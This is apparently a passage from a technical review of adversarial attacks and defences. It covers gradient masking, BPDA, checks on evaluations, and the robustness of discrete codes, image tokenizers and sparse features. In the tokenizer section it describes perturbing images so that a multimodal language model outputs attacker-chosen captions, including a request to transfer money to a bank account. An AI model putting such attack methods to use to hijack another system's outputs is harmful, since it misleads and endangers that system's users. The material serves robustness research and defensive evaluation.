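Long computations cause a different problem. Working backwards through a loop multiplies the slopes of all its steps, so the gradient tends to vanish or explode. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than a billionth of it remains. PixelDefend, a defence of this type, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, then classifies the replacement. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

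Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

### Attacking through a smooth substitute

Athalye and colleagues attacked rounding, and PixelDefend's long loop as well, with a method that they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Write $g$ for the rounding step and $f$ for the network that follows it. BPDA changes only the way the attack computes its gradient:

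1. Run the real system, rounding included, and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through $f$ as usual, as far as the output of the rounding step.
3. For the rounding step, use the slope of a smooth function that resembles it. A rounded value is close to the original, so the function that returns its input unchanged will do, and its slope is 1.
4. Continue back to the image and take an ordinary PGD step.

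With that choice of substitute, the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example above, suppose brightening the pixel would raise the loss. The attack now increases the pixel's value from 0.34 until it passes 0.35 and the system rounds it to 0.4. Each step is only roughly right, so BPDA often needs more steps than PGD does on an ordinary network. The forward run has to use the real system. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both directions, the attack was either useless or many times less effective.

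"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested these methods on defenses from nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to an attacker with full access to the model, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding, a discrete code for brightness values, was among the six. The other two defenses were forms of adversarial training.

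Inventors responded by designing adaptive attacks against their own defences, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted this. It argues that nobody can fully automate such attacks, because each has to exploit the details of one defence. The paper allows that some of the techniques behind these defences might improve robustness, but the failed evaluations are no longer evidence of that, so the techniques need better tests.

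### Checks on an evaluation

A defender has to show that no permitted attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Most checks therefore look for signs that the attack was weaker than it should have been. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a long checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. These checks matter most for new representations:

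- Assume that the attacker knows the whole design. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image.
- Run attacks that need no gradient, including some that use only the predicted label. They have less information than PGD, so they should do worse. If they fool the model on images where PGD fails, the design is probably masking its gradient. Randomised models can defeat these attacks too, so their failure proves little there.
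- Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a max-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. A model that still scores well at this budget has exposed a fault in the attack.
- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished. At 8/255, attacks with gradients usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but those without may need more than 100,000 queries.
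- Fix the random numbers. The attack should succeed against a single known draw before anyone trusts its failure against changing ones.
- Transfer attacks from a similar undefended network. This avoids the hidden gradient altogether.
- Remove the component that is supposed to provide the robustness. If the rest of the system still resists, some other component is probably disrupting the attack.
- Combine the results of all attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each fool 30% of the images, and no image falls to both, true robustness is at most 40%. Reporting the better attack alone would give 70%.
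- Check the size of the final perturbation with a separate script that compares the attacked image with the original and shares no code with the attack.

Testing with random noise cannot replace these checks. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system failing once in a billion random trials has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them.

Passing every check doesn't prove robustness either. Athalye and colleagues proposed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as single-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, but warned that these might not cover every case. Others later treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, particularly for defences that add random noise.

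A more direct test checks whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) keeps the defended model's features and builds a new two-class classifier on top of them, with adversarial examples planted within the perturbation budget. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new classifier. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the model is robust. This test suits new representations well because it keeps the representation and replaces only the classifier.

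Robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. Carlini says in his talk that he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doubts anyone can do this for a language model. An attacker trying to make an image classifier output a wrong label has a precise goal and a smooth loss to optimise. There is no agreed formula for a rule like "Never explain how to build a bomb", and the attacker has to search over discrete words. Surviving its inventors' attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works for a language model than for an image classifier.

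### A dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

One recent defence did well against AutoAttack but largely failed against an attack designed specifically for that defence. The first version of the specialised attack was invalid, which shows that both defenders and attackers can make mistakes when testing robustness.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to build a network whose representation agrees with human vision. Their design combines several views of the image with the predictions of several layers. It makes four copies of each CIFAR image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and gives them to the network together. The researchers took the idea partly from the eye's small, constant movements.

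The reason for using several layers comes from an experiment in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe on every layer of a ResNet-152, a deep image network, and attacked the final prediction. When an attack changed the final answer from dog to car, the probes on most of the earlier layers still classified the image as a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. It should therefore be harder to fool all three parts at once.

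To combine the predictions, the researchers devised a rule called CrossMax. Write $Z_{n,c}$ for the score that predictor $n$ gives to class $c$. The rule makes two subtractions, in this order:

$$Z'_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{k} Z_{n,k}, \qquad Z''_{n,c} = Z'_{n,c} - \max_{m} Z'_{m,c}$$

The left-hand subtraction sets every predictor's top score to zero, so no predictor can dominate by producing huge numbers. The other sets each class's top score across predictors to zero, so a class gains nothing from a very high score by one predictor. The final score of a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so fooling a single layer is not enough. When the predictors are separate networks of similar quality, the median is used instead.

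Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such models without adversarial training and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. That put the ensemble just behind the leaderboard's best network on CIFAR-10 and about five points ahead of the best one on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so it is uncertain by about eight points either way. The CIFAR-100 figure also calls for caution, because the same table lists only 37.32% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks, though the difference may come from the fresh noise that the model adds at every run.

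The researchers also reported that following the gradient towards a class produced recognisable pictures of that class. They proposed that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will be robust.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) replied that the defence mainly hid its gradient. The noise and shifts make the gradient random. CrossMax adds abrupt changes, because its maxima and third-highest value depend on a few predictors at a time, and those predictors change with the image. They found that tiny steps can change the loss sharply, so the local slope is a poor guide for an attacker. Their first attack reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

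Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that that result was wrong because the attack code exceeded the budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160/255, or 0.63 of the brightness range, which is more than enough to turn any picture plain grey. Two of the attackers acknowledged the mistake within days.

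In February 2025 Zhang and colleagues published an amended attack and added a separate script to verify the budget. The defence still did badly:

| Test set | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Robust accuracy under the amended attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also describe the CIFAR-100 result as an attack success rate of over 85%, compared with 52% for AutoAttack. Both rates count as successes the 35.9% of images that the model misclassified without any attack. Of the images it classified correctly, AutoAttack changed the answer on about 25% and the adaptive attack on about 79%, so the adaptive attack was about three times as effective, a wider gap than the published rates suggest.

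One of Fort's two replies, both made before the amended results, was that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a simplified demonstration version. With a stronger model that used all 54 layers, and an attack that respected the budget, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This supports his claim that some robustness remains, but unless he measured far more than 20%, the result is well below the original 48% and the accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks. It is also an upper bound, and it comes from one of the defence's inventors.

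His other reply was that many correctly bounded attacks change what people see, so it may be unfair to count them as failures of the model. At a lecture he showed two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same wrong answers as the model. So a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter a person's judgement of a very small picture, at least when the choices are limited. Two selected images aren't enough to tell how often this happens. That would require asking people to label a random sample of successfully attacked images, along with the originals.

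Even if the perturbation budget is too large, it is the same for every network on the leaderboard. It would explain the low score only if the adversarially trained networks were keeping answers that people would change, and nobody in the dispute showed that they were.

The amended attack showed that the version Zhang and colleagues tested was far less robust than it had appeared under AutoAttack. Combining resolutions or layers may still be of some use, since 13.6% is above zero. But the result weakens the proposed link between meaningful gradients and robustness. Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to produce recognisable features, but the ensemble suggests that a model can have gradients people recognise and still be easy to attack.

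### What a proof adds

A certificate, meaning a proof of robustness, would have settled the main question in this dispute, because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. A correct proof holds even if the model's gradients are hidden, and no later attack can lower the certified figure.

Robustness is hard to prove. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that verifying even modestly sized ordinary networks was often computationally intractable. The best networks without proofs also appeared far more robust than the best networks with proofs.

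A certificate also has limits. It applies only to particular images, usually those in the test set, not to new ones. It covers only the stated kind of change, not rotations or stickers. It guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that always answers "frog" is perfectly stable, so evaluators count only images that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying that way. The software that produces the proof can be wrong too. *Auto-ART* reports that a test suite called SoundnessBench found bugs in three established neural-network verifiers.

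## Do discrete codes resist attack better than continuous vectors?

A discrete code restricts the representation to a fixed list of vectors, the codebook. The encoder computes a vector $h$ as usual, and the system then replaces it with the nearest of the $K$ entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$, a step called vector quantisation:

$$q(h) = \arg\min_{k} \|h - e_k\|_2$$

All vectors whose nearest entry is $e_a$ form a cell, and they all get the code $a$. If an attack moves the embedding but leaves it inside its cell, the later layers receive the same input as they would without the attack. Adversarial perturbations are small, so it seems rounding should erase most of them.

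### When rounding erases a perturbation

The perturbation is small in the input, however, and the rounding usually happens after an encoder has processed it. Suppose that the encoder stretches distances by a factor $S$ in the direction the attacker chooses. If the embedding starts exactly on an entry, and the nearest other entry is a distance $D$ away in that direction, the code switches when

$$S\,\|\delta\| > \frac{D}{2}$$

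Most embeddings start somewhere between entries, which makes the attacker's job easier. The distance from $h$, in the cell of $e_a$, to its boundary with the cell of $e_b$ is

$$\frac{\|h-e_b\|^2 - \|h-e_a\|^2}{2\,\|e_a-e_b\|}$$

If codebook entries are 2 apart and the encoder stretches distances 50-fold, an input change of length 0.02 moves the embedding by 1, from an entry to the boundary. Any further change switches the code. If the embedding starts 0.6 of the way to the boundary, a change of 0.008 is enough to reach it. The usual max-norm budget on CIFAR-10 allows changes of length up to 1.74, which is 87 times the 0.02 needed to reach the boundary from an entry.

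Spacing the entries more widely doesn't help if the encoder spreads its embeddings to match, because only the ratio of spacing to stretch matters. Crossing a boundary also enlarges the attacker's change, as it does with rounded brightness values. In this example, the encoder's output moved by 1, but the input to the later layers moved by 2.

### Rounding pixels and patches

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, rounds brightness values directly, without a learned encoder. Each value becomes a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter values. In a ten-level example from *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), 0.33 becomes 1110000000. The encoding was meant to break the largely linear behaviour of networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up to a big one. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Buckman found that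 combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training gave higher robustness than adversarial training with PGD on ordinary inputs.

This probably couldn't work by rounding alone. Ten levels have nine thresholds, and the attacker can push any value within 8/255 of a threshold across it. If brightness is spread evenly, about 56% of values are that close, or some 1,700 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. With more levels, even more values would be within reach.

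Athalye and colleagues noticed a sign of gradient masking in the original results. Attacks with full access to the defended network left it with 80% accuracy, but perturbations copied from another adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network had kept 50% accuracy under the original attack, but Athalye and colleagues found no measurable improvement over an ordinary network when they used BPDA, which replaces the rounding with a smooth substitute. Adding the code to adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone. *Stochastic Substitute Training* attacked the same defence by training substitute models and computing the perturbations on those.

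In *SymDNN*, Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti round small patches of the image instead of single values. They cut the CIFAR-10 training images into about 38.5 million patches and grouped similar ones into 2,048 clusters, each with a symbol and an average patch. At test time, the system replaces every patch of the new image with the average patch of a cluster chosen at random from the 25 nearest, then passes the rebuilt image to an ordinary network. The researchers designed the system for small devices, where a large adversarially trained network may not fit.

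Against BPDA, SymDNN kept 23% accuracy at 8/255 and 42% at 4/255. Dey and colleagues argue that SymDNN resists the attack because its mapping from patches to symbols comes from a huge dataset and is therefore hard to approximate. That seems doubtful, because BPDA doesn't need to reproduce the mapping. The rebuilt image is close enough to the original that ImageNet accuracy falls by less than half a point, so an attacker can substitute the identity function for the mapping.

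The other results also suggest that 23% is too high. AutoAttack left 21% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. In the same table, an attacker who ignored SymDNN and ran AutoAttack on the bare network left only 10% at 8/255. An attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it, so the true figure is at most 10% if that entry is correct. The entry may be wrong, since another table in the paper gives 49% for what appears to be the same test. Under the paper's version of BPDA, an adversarially trained network kept 60% at 8/255. Dey and colleagues say that hidden gradients may explain SymDNN's better scores against other fully informed attacks, and they don't claim that it can stop every attack.

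### Discrete tokens in vision transformers

When raw patches are rounded, a clustering algorithm determines what information is lost. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) instead used a learned encoder, trained with a codebook and a decoder to reconstruct images from discrete tokens. They gave the tokens to a vision transformer, either alone or joined to the usual continuous vector for each patch. They expected the tokens to keep shape but lose fine texture, so the transformer would have to rely more on how the patches fit together.

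On natural shifts in the data, this worked well. These are accuracies for a medium-sized transformer trained on ImageNet:

| Test images | Continuous patches | Discrete tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78.73% | 78.67% | 79.48% |
| Sketches | 28.60% | 39.10% | 34.59% |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 10.39% | 22.19% | 19.38% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 38.15% | 48.82% | 44.77% |

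Mao and colleagues also replaced the tokens with continuous features from a network of the same design as the token encoder. The gains disappeared, and accuracy on sketches was at most 25.50%. So discreteness seems to matter for this kind of robustness.

The size of the codebook mattered much less. With a smaller encoder, increasing the codebook from 1,024 to 8,192 entries lowered accuracy on restyled photographs from 21.95% to 20.94% and raised it on sketches from 35.02% to 35.72%. The middle size, 4,096, did best on ordinary photographs, at 77.31%. A bigger codebook brings the code closer to a continuous one, so the slight loss on restyled photographs fits the idea that coarse rounding removes texture. But all of these differences are small, and none of the tests involved a deliberate attacker.

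In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, another group (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacked the version that uses both kinds of input. It reached 45.76% accuracy under FGSM, the single-step attack, compared with 44.32% for a similar transformer without tokens. On a set of images perturbed in advance to fool other networks, the version with tokens scored 44.91% and the one without scored 45.24%. Tokens therefore gave almost no advantage on either test, despite the large advantage they gave on sketches. These results don't isolate the effect of discreteness, because the network with tokens also received unrounded pixels that an attacker could use. A single-step attack is also too weak to establish how robust either network is.

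Another result in the same paper suggests that training affects robustness. Training the token-free transformer on images that had been perturbed and then passed through a codebook raised its accuracy under FGSM from 44.32% to 51.82%, a much bigger change than the tokens had made.

### A case where coarse rounding seems to help

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies rounding to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The method rounds each number in the agent's observation to an entry in that number's own small codebook, then trains the agent on the rounded values. No encoder comes before the rounding, so none can amplify the perturbation first. The codebooks have 8 or 16 entries for simulated robots and only 4 for Atari video games. With fewer entries,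 each covers a wider range of values, so a given perturbation pushes fewer numbers across a boundary.

In the game Freeway, an ordinary agent's score fell from 33.9 to 0 under a ten-step PGD attack at 3/255. The agent with rounding scored 32.9 under the same attack and 28.1 at 5/255. Rounding to evenly spaced levels worked almost as well, scoring 32.7 and 27.8, so most of the gain in this game came from coarse rounding rather than from learning where to put the entries. The defence failed in Pong at 10/255, where the agent scored −20.3, close to the minimum of −21.

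The table shows normalised rewards for three of the five simulated robots, averaged over a range of budgets and over random noise and two kinds of PGD attack. The last two columns give results with an existing method that trains the agent to act consistently on perturbed observations.

| Robot | Ordinary agent | With rounding | With robust training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 55.7 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
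| Hopper | 46.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 |

Rounding matched robust training on the walker but fell well short of it on the other two. Combining them scored a few points higher than robust training alone, which is some evidence that the two do different things. Rounding too coarsely, with too few entries, made agents perform worse even without an attack, while 32 entries gave little protection.

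These gains are plausible because nothing amplifies the perturbation before the rounding. Many game screens also consist of flat colours, so a codebook entry can match each common colour and keep it far from any rounding boundary. But the attacks were weak. Luu and colleagues note that earlier work found the most powerful attackers by training them with reinforcement learning, and the scores above don't include such attackers. Ten steps of PGD against a rounded input may also miss many successful perturbations.

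### Attacks on image tokenizers

Discrete codes have since become common for a reason unrelated to security. An image tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of codebook entries, which a language model can process and generate much as it does words. TiTok, for example, represents a 256 × 256-pixel picture with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, and UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each.

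Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked these systems at the point that the stretching argument identifies as weak. Write $h_i(x)$ for the encoder's output for token $i$ before rounding. The attack looks for the permitted perturbation that moves all $T$ of these vectors as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big\|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\big\|_2^2$$

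The attacker needs the encoder but not the codebook, the correct label or any knowledge of what the tokens are for. The attack was weaker when it compared vectors after rounding instead of before. In a test on ten easy ImageNet classes with a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 50.2% when the attack used rounded vectors and to 37.8% when it used unrounded ones.

Rounding absorbed very little of the perturbation. At a budget of 2/255, successful attacks on the larger of two TiTok models changed 122.8 of the 128 tokens on average, and at 4/255 they changed 127.0. Attacks that failed to change the final classification still changed 118.3 and 126.0 tokens. The classification may have survived because the new entries often resemble the old ones or because the later layers tolerate the substitutions. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of an attack's success, but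 it directly measures whether rounding absorbs the perturbation.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured classification robustness by running AutoAttack on the whole system, with gradients that skip the rounding step. UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 0.0% at 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget. FuseLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and relies on TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6% on the ten easy classes. On two tests where it had to find the right picture for a query combining an image and text, its accuracy fell from about 70% to between 5% and 8%. A language model that uses UniTok to process images answered 66.9% of questions about pictures correctly before the attack and 10.0% after.

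An attacker can also choose what the system outputs. Using only the tokenizer, the researchers perturbed a still life of fruit until its vectors approached those of a photograph of a dog, and the language model captioned it as a Samoyed resting among autumn leaves. When they also had access to the language model, they made it caption a street scene with a request to transfer money to a bank account. These are selected examples, so they show that such control is possible, but not how often it works.

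### Retraining the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then used their attack for adversarial training. They kept the codebook and everything after it fixed, and adjusted only the encoder's weights $\theta$ so that a perturbed image would give nearly the same vectors as the original encoder gives for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

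Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of images, which needn't have labels. One pass through ImageNet was enough to change the results considerably. The retrained tokenizers in this table had a training budget of 8/255, and the attacks had a budget of 4/255 and targeted the whole system:

| Task | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy classes (FuseLIP) | 93.6% | 0.0% | 89.6% | 48.8% |
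| ImageNet (UniTok) | 67.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 23.6% |
| Questions about pictures (UniTok) | 66.9% | 6.4% | 59.1% | 39.4% |

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, and the loss grows with the size of the perturbations used in training. At 16/255, UniTok's clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 42.3% with no further gain in robustness. The best robust accuracy among these ImageNet results, 25.6%, is far below the 59.68% of the leading continuous network on RobustBench. The comparison is unfair to UniTok, which classifies by matching pictures to text and never trained on the ImageNet labels, but it shows no advantage for discrete codes.

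The label-free attack no longer changed any tokens for most of the retrained TiTok models. This overstates their stability, because the encoder had been trained against that attack. UniTok with a training budget of 4/255 kept 62.5% accuracy on ImageNet under the label-free attack at 4/255, but only 10.5% under AutoAttack.

Training the whole system with labels gave more robustness on the task it was trained for. On the ten easy classes at 2/255, it reached 79.4%, compared with 64.4% for retraining the encoder alone without labels. On the two picture-finding tests, however, the tokenizer trained with labels kept only 9.6% and 21.6% under attack, while the label-free one kept 42.2% and 48.0%. Because a tokenizer serves many tasks, this is a practical reason to prefer the label-free method, which also took less than half the time per training step.

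Retraining changed only the encoder's weights in these systems, leaving the codebook, the number of tokens and the rounding rule the same. The improvement therefore came from training the encoder to amplify perturbations less. The method doesn't depend on a codebook either, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on CLIP, an image encoder with continuous outputs.

Rounding might still help a robust encoder by erasing the small movements that remain, as it may have done for the robustly trained robots. A test would compare two encoders with the same adversarial training, one with a codebook and one without, under attacks designed for each. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they leave the effect of codebook size on a tokenizer's robustness to future work.

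## Do sparse features resist attack better than dense ones?

A sparse code describes each input with a few active features and leaves the rest at zero. If superposition causes much of the vulnerability to attack, sparse codes should reduce it. A network that sets every weak activation to zero removes most of an attacker's small changes to overlapping features before they reach the next layer. Codes with few active features are also less likely to overlap by accident.

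Researchers also call a network sparse when only a few of its neurons or weights matter. This property is different from having sparse features, and it can make attacks easier.

### Counting accidental overlaps

Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, calculated how often a random code would be mistaken for a stored one. Suppose that a code has $n$ bits. A stored pattern sets $w$ of them to 1, and a new input sets $a$ of them to 1. The number of possible inputs that share exactly $b$ active bits with the pattern is

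$$\binom{w}{b}\binom{n-w}{a-b}$$

The left factor counts the ways to choose the shared bits from the pattern's active ones, and the right factor counts the ways to place the remaining bits where the pattern has zeros. If the system declares a match whenever at least $\theta$ bits agree, a random input matches with probability

$$P = \frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{w}\binom{w}{b}\binom{n-w}{a-b}}{\binom{n}{a}}$$

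Their example has 24 active bits and a threshold of 12, so the system still recognises a pattern that has lost half its active bits. With 200 bits in total, the probability that a random code with 24 active bits matches is about six in ten million. With 1,000 bits, it falls to about three in a million billion. But if half of the input's bits are active, the probability stays near 58% however long the code is. The code therefore has to be both long and sparse to keep false matches rare.

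This calculation assumes that the other code is random, but an attacker looks for an input change that switches on 12 particular bits. The formula doesn't give the size of that change, which depends on how much the encoder amplifies small changes, as it does with codebooks.

Ahmad and Scheinkman also point out that real features vary in strength instead of being simply on or off. If one feature is much stronger than the rest, sharing that feature alone can be enough for a match, so an attacker could try to produce one.

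Their experiments used only random noise. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept only the most active units in each layer. They then turned up to half of the pixels, chosen at random, nearly white. Across all noise levels, the best sparse network labelled about 94% of the images correctly, compared with 88% for the best dense one. Without noise, the dense network was slightly better, at 99.31% against 99.09%. Sparse networks also did better on spoken words mixed with white noise.

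*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports the reverse link, in which training networks to handle random noise made their neurons fire sparsely. Sparsity and noise tolerance therefore seem to go together.

### Keeping only the strongest units

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, used nearly the same selection rule as a defence. Instead of setting only negative outputs to zero, their network keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each whole layer and sets all the others to zero:

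$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the setting with the best results on CIFAR-10, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's outputs.

Xiao and colleagues aimed to destroy the gradient, not to reduce overlap between codes. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and a layer outputs 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00. The rule keeps the first two values and sets the third to 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the rule keeps the first and third instead and sets the second to 0. The next layer applies different weights to the third feature than to the second, so its output jumps. In a wide layer, such swaps happen so often that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues expected even BPDA to fail, because the errors of a smooth substitute would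 build up from layer to layer.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* got around this without a substitute. Near an unmodified image, the loss stayed flat and then jumped, even when the perturbation changed the input by less than 0.1%. The attack therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps, and followed this average for 100 steps. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255:

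| Training | Ordinary activation, original attacks | k-winners-take-all, original attacks | k-winners-take-all, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The original attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted. Only one attack had no access to the defended network's gradient. It copied perturbations from another network, which often works badly even against undefended networks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls that attack a weak test, because the attacker could neither query the defended network nor use all of its training data.

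The most damaging result is in the bottom row of the table, where k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives. This is probably because jumps in the loss keep PGD from finding harmful perturbations during training, so the network never learns to resist them.

The failure also weakens the argument from overlap, which depends on the same features staying active when the input changes slightly. Here, a tiny change can replace some of them. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping fewer units makes each jump larger. Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks used almost the same rule, so their good scores under noise don't show how they would perform under attack.

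### Suppressing small deviations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from networks that already resisted attack and made their features sparser afterwards. They ran the training set through the network once and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, meaning one feature measured at every position in the image. Before each activation function, they then inserted this step:

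$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sparse here means that fewer features deviate from their mean. If a channel's values follow a bell curve and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the step replaces about a fifth of them with the mean. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are the most common and so carry the least information. The classifier hardly needs these small variations, but an attacker can use them.

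On one CIFAR-10 network, setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 73.87% to 74.74% and lowered clean accuracy only from 93.27% to 93.24%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 lowered both accuracies below their original values. On leading networks, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 (to 75.28%), 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 (to 44.78%) and 2.6 points on ImageNet (to 62.12%).

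The inserted step has zero slope near the mean, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks the gradient. They argue that some of the gain is real, because robustness also improved against attacks that use no gradient, and because an attack designed for MeanSparse removed only a little of the improvement.

On CIFAR-100, a better-suited attack removed all of the robustness gain from MeanSparse. RobustBench lists the modified network at 42.25% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, 2.5 points below its AutoAttack score. The unmodified network scores 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the strongest known attack, so adding MeanSparse seems to have made it very slightly less robust.

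Amini and colleagues may have contributed to the overestimate by searching for the $\alpha$ that gave the highest robust accuracy without hurting clean accuracy. If the flat step hinders the attack used in that search, the search will tend to select values that hide the gradient well. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were also measured with AutoAttack, so they need the same check. The method doesn't help networks trained in the ordinary way, which suggests the robustness comes from adversarial training.

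### When a few neurons or directions dominate

Engineers often make networks smaller by removing whole neurons, or by replacing a weight matrix with a simpler one that acts along fewer directions. This reduces accuracy only slightly if a few neurons or directions already dominate. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call such networks compressible and argue that this dominance makes them easier to attack.

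The reason is clearest for directions. A weight matrix $W$ stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all the squared weights, whose square root is the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$. Suppose that a matrix has 100 directions and a Frobenius norm of 10:

| Singular values | Worst-case stretch | Typical stretch of random noise |
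|---|---|---|
| 100 equal ones | 1 | 1 |
| 4 equal ones, the rest zero | 5 | 1 |
| 1, the rest zero | 10 | 1 |

The root-mean-square stretch, $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{100}$ (last column), is the same in every row, so concentrating the weights doesn't make random noise more harmful on average. But an attacker who finds the dominant direction gains a factor of ten.

Barsbey and colleagues give a general upper bound on the worst-case stretch $\|W\|_2$:

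$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $h$ is the number of directions, $k$ is the number of dominant ones, $\epsilon$ is the other directions' share of the sum of the singular values, and $\beta$ measures how unequal the dominant ones are. The bound rises as $k$ falls. It is loose, since it gives 25 for the matrix with four equal directions, where the true value is 5. An upper bound can also rise while the true value stays the same, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

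A similar argument applies to neurons when the attack has a max-norm budget. The attacker can change every input value at once, each in whichever direction raises the neuron's output, so the output rises by the budget times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. If a few neurons have most of the weight, their sums are large.

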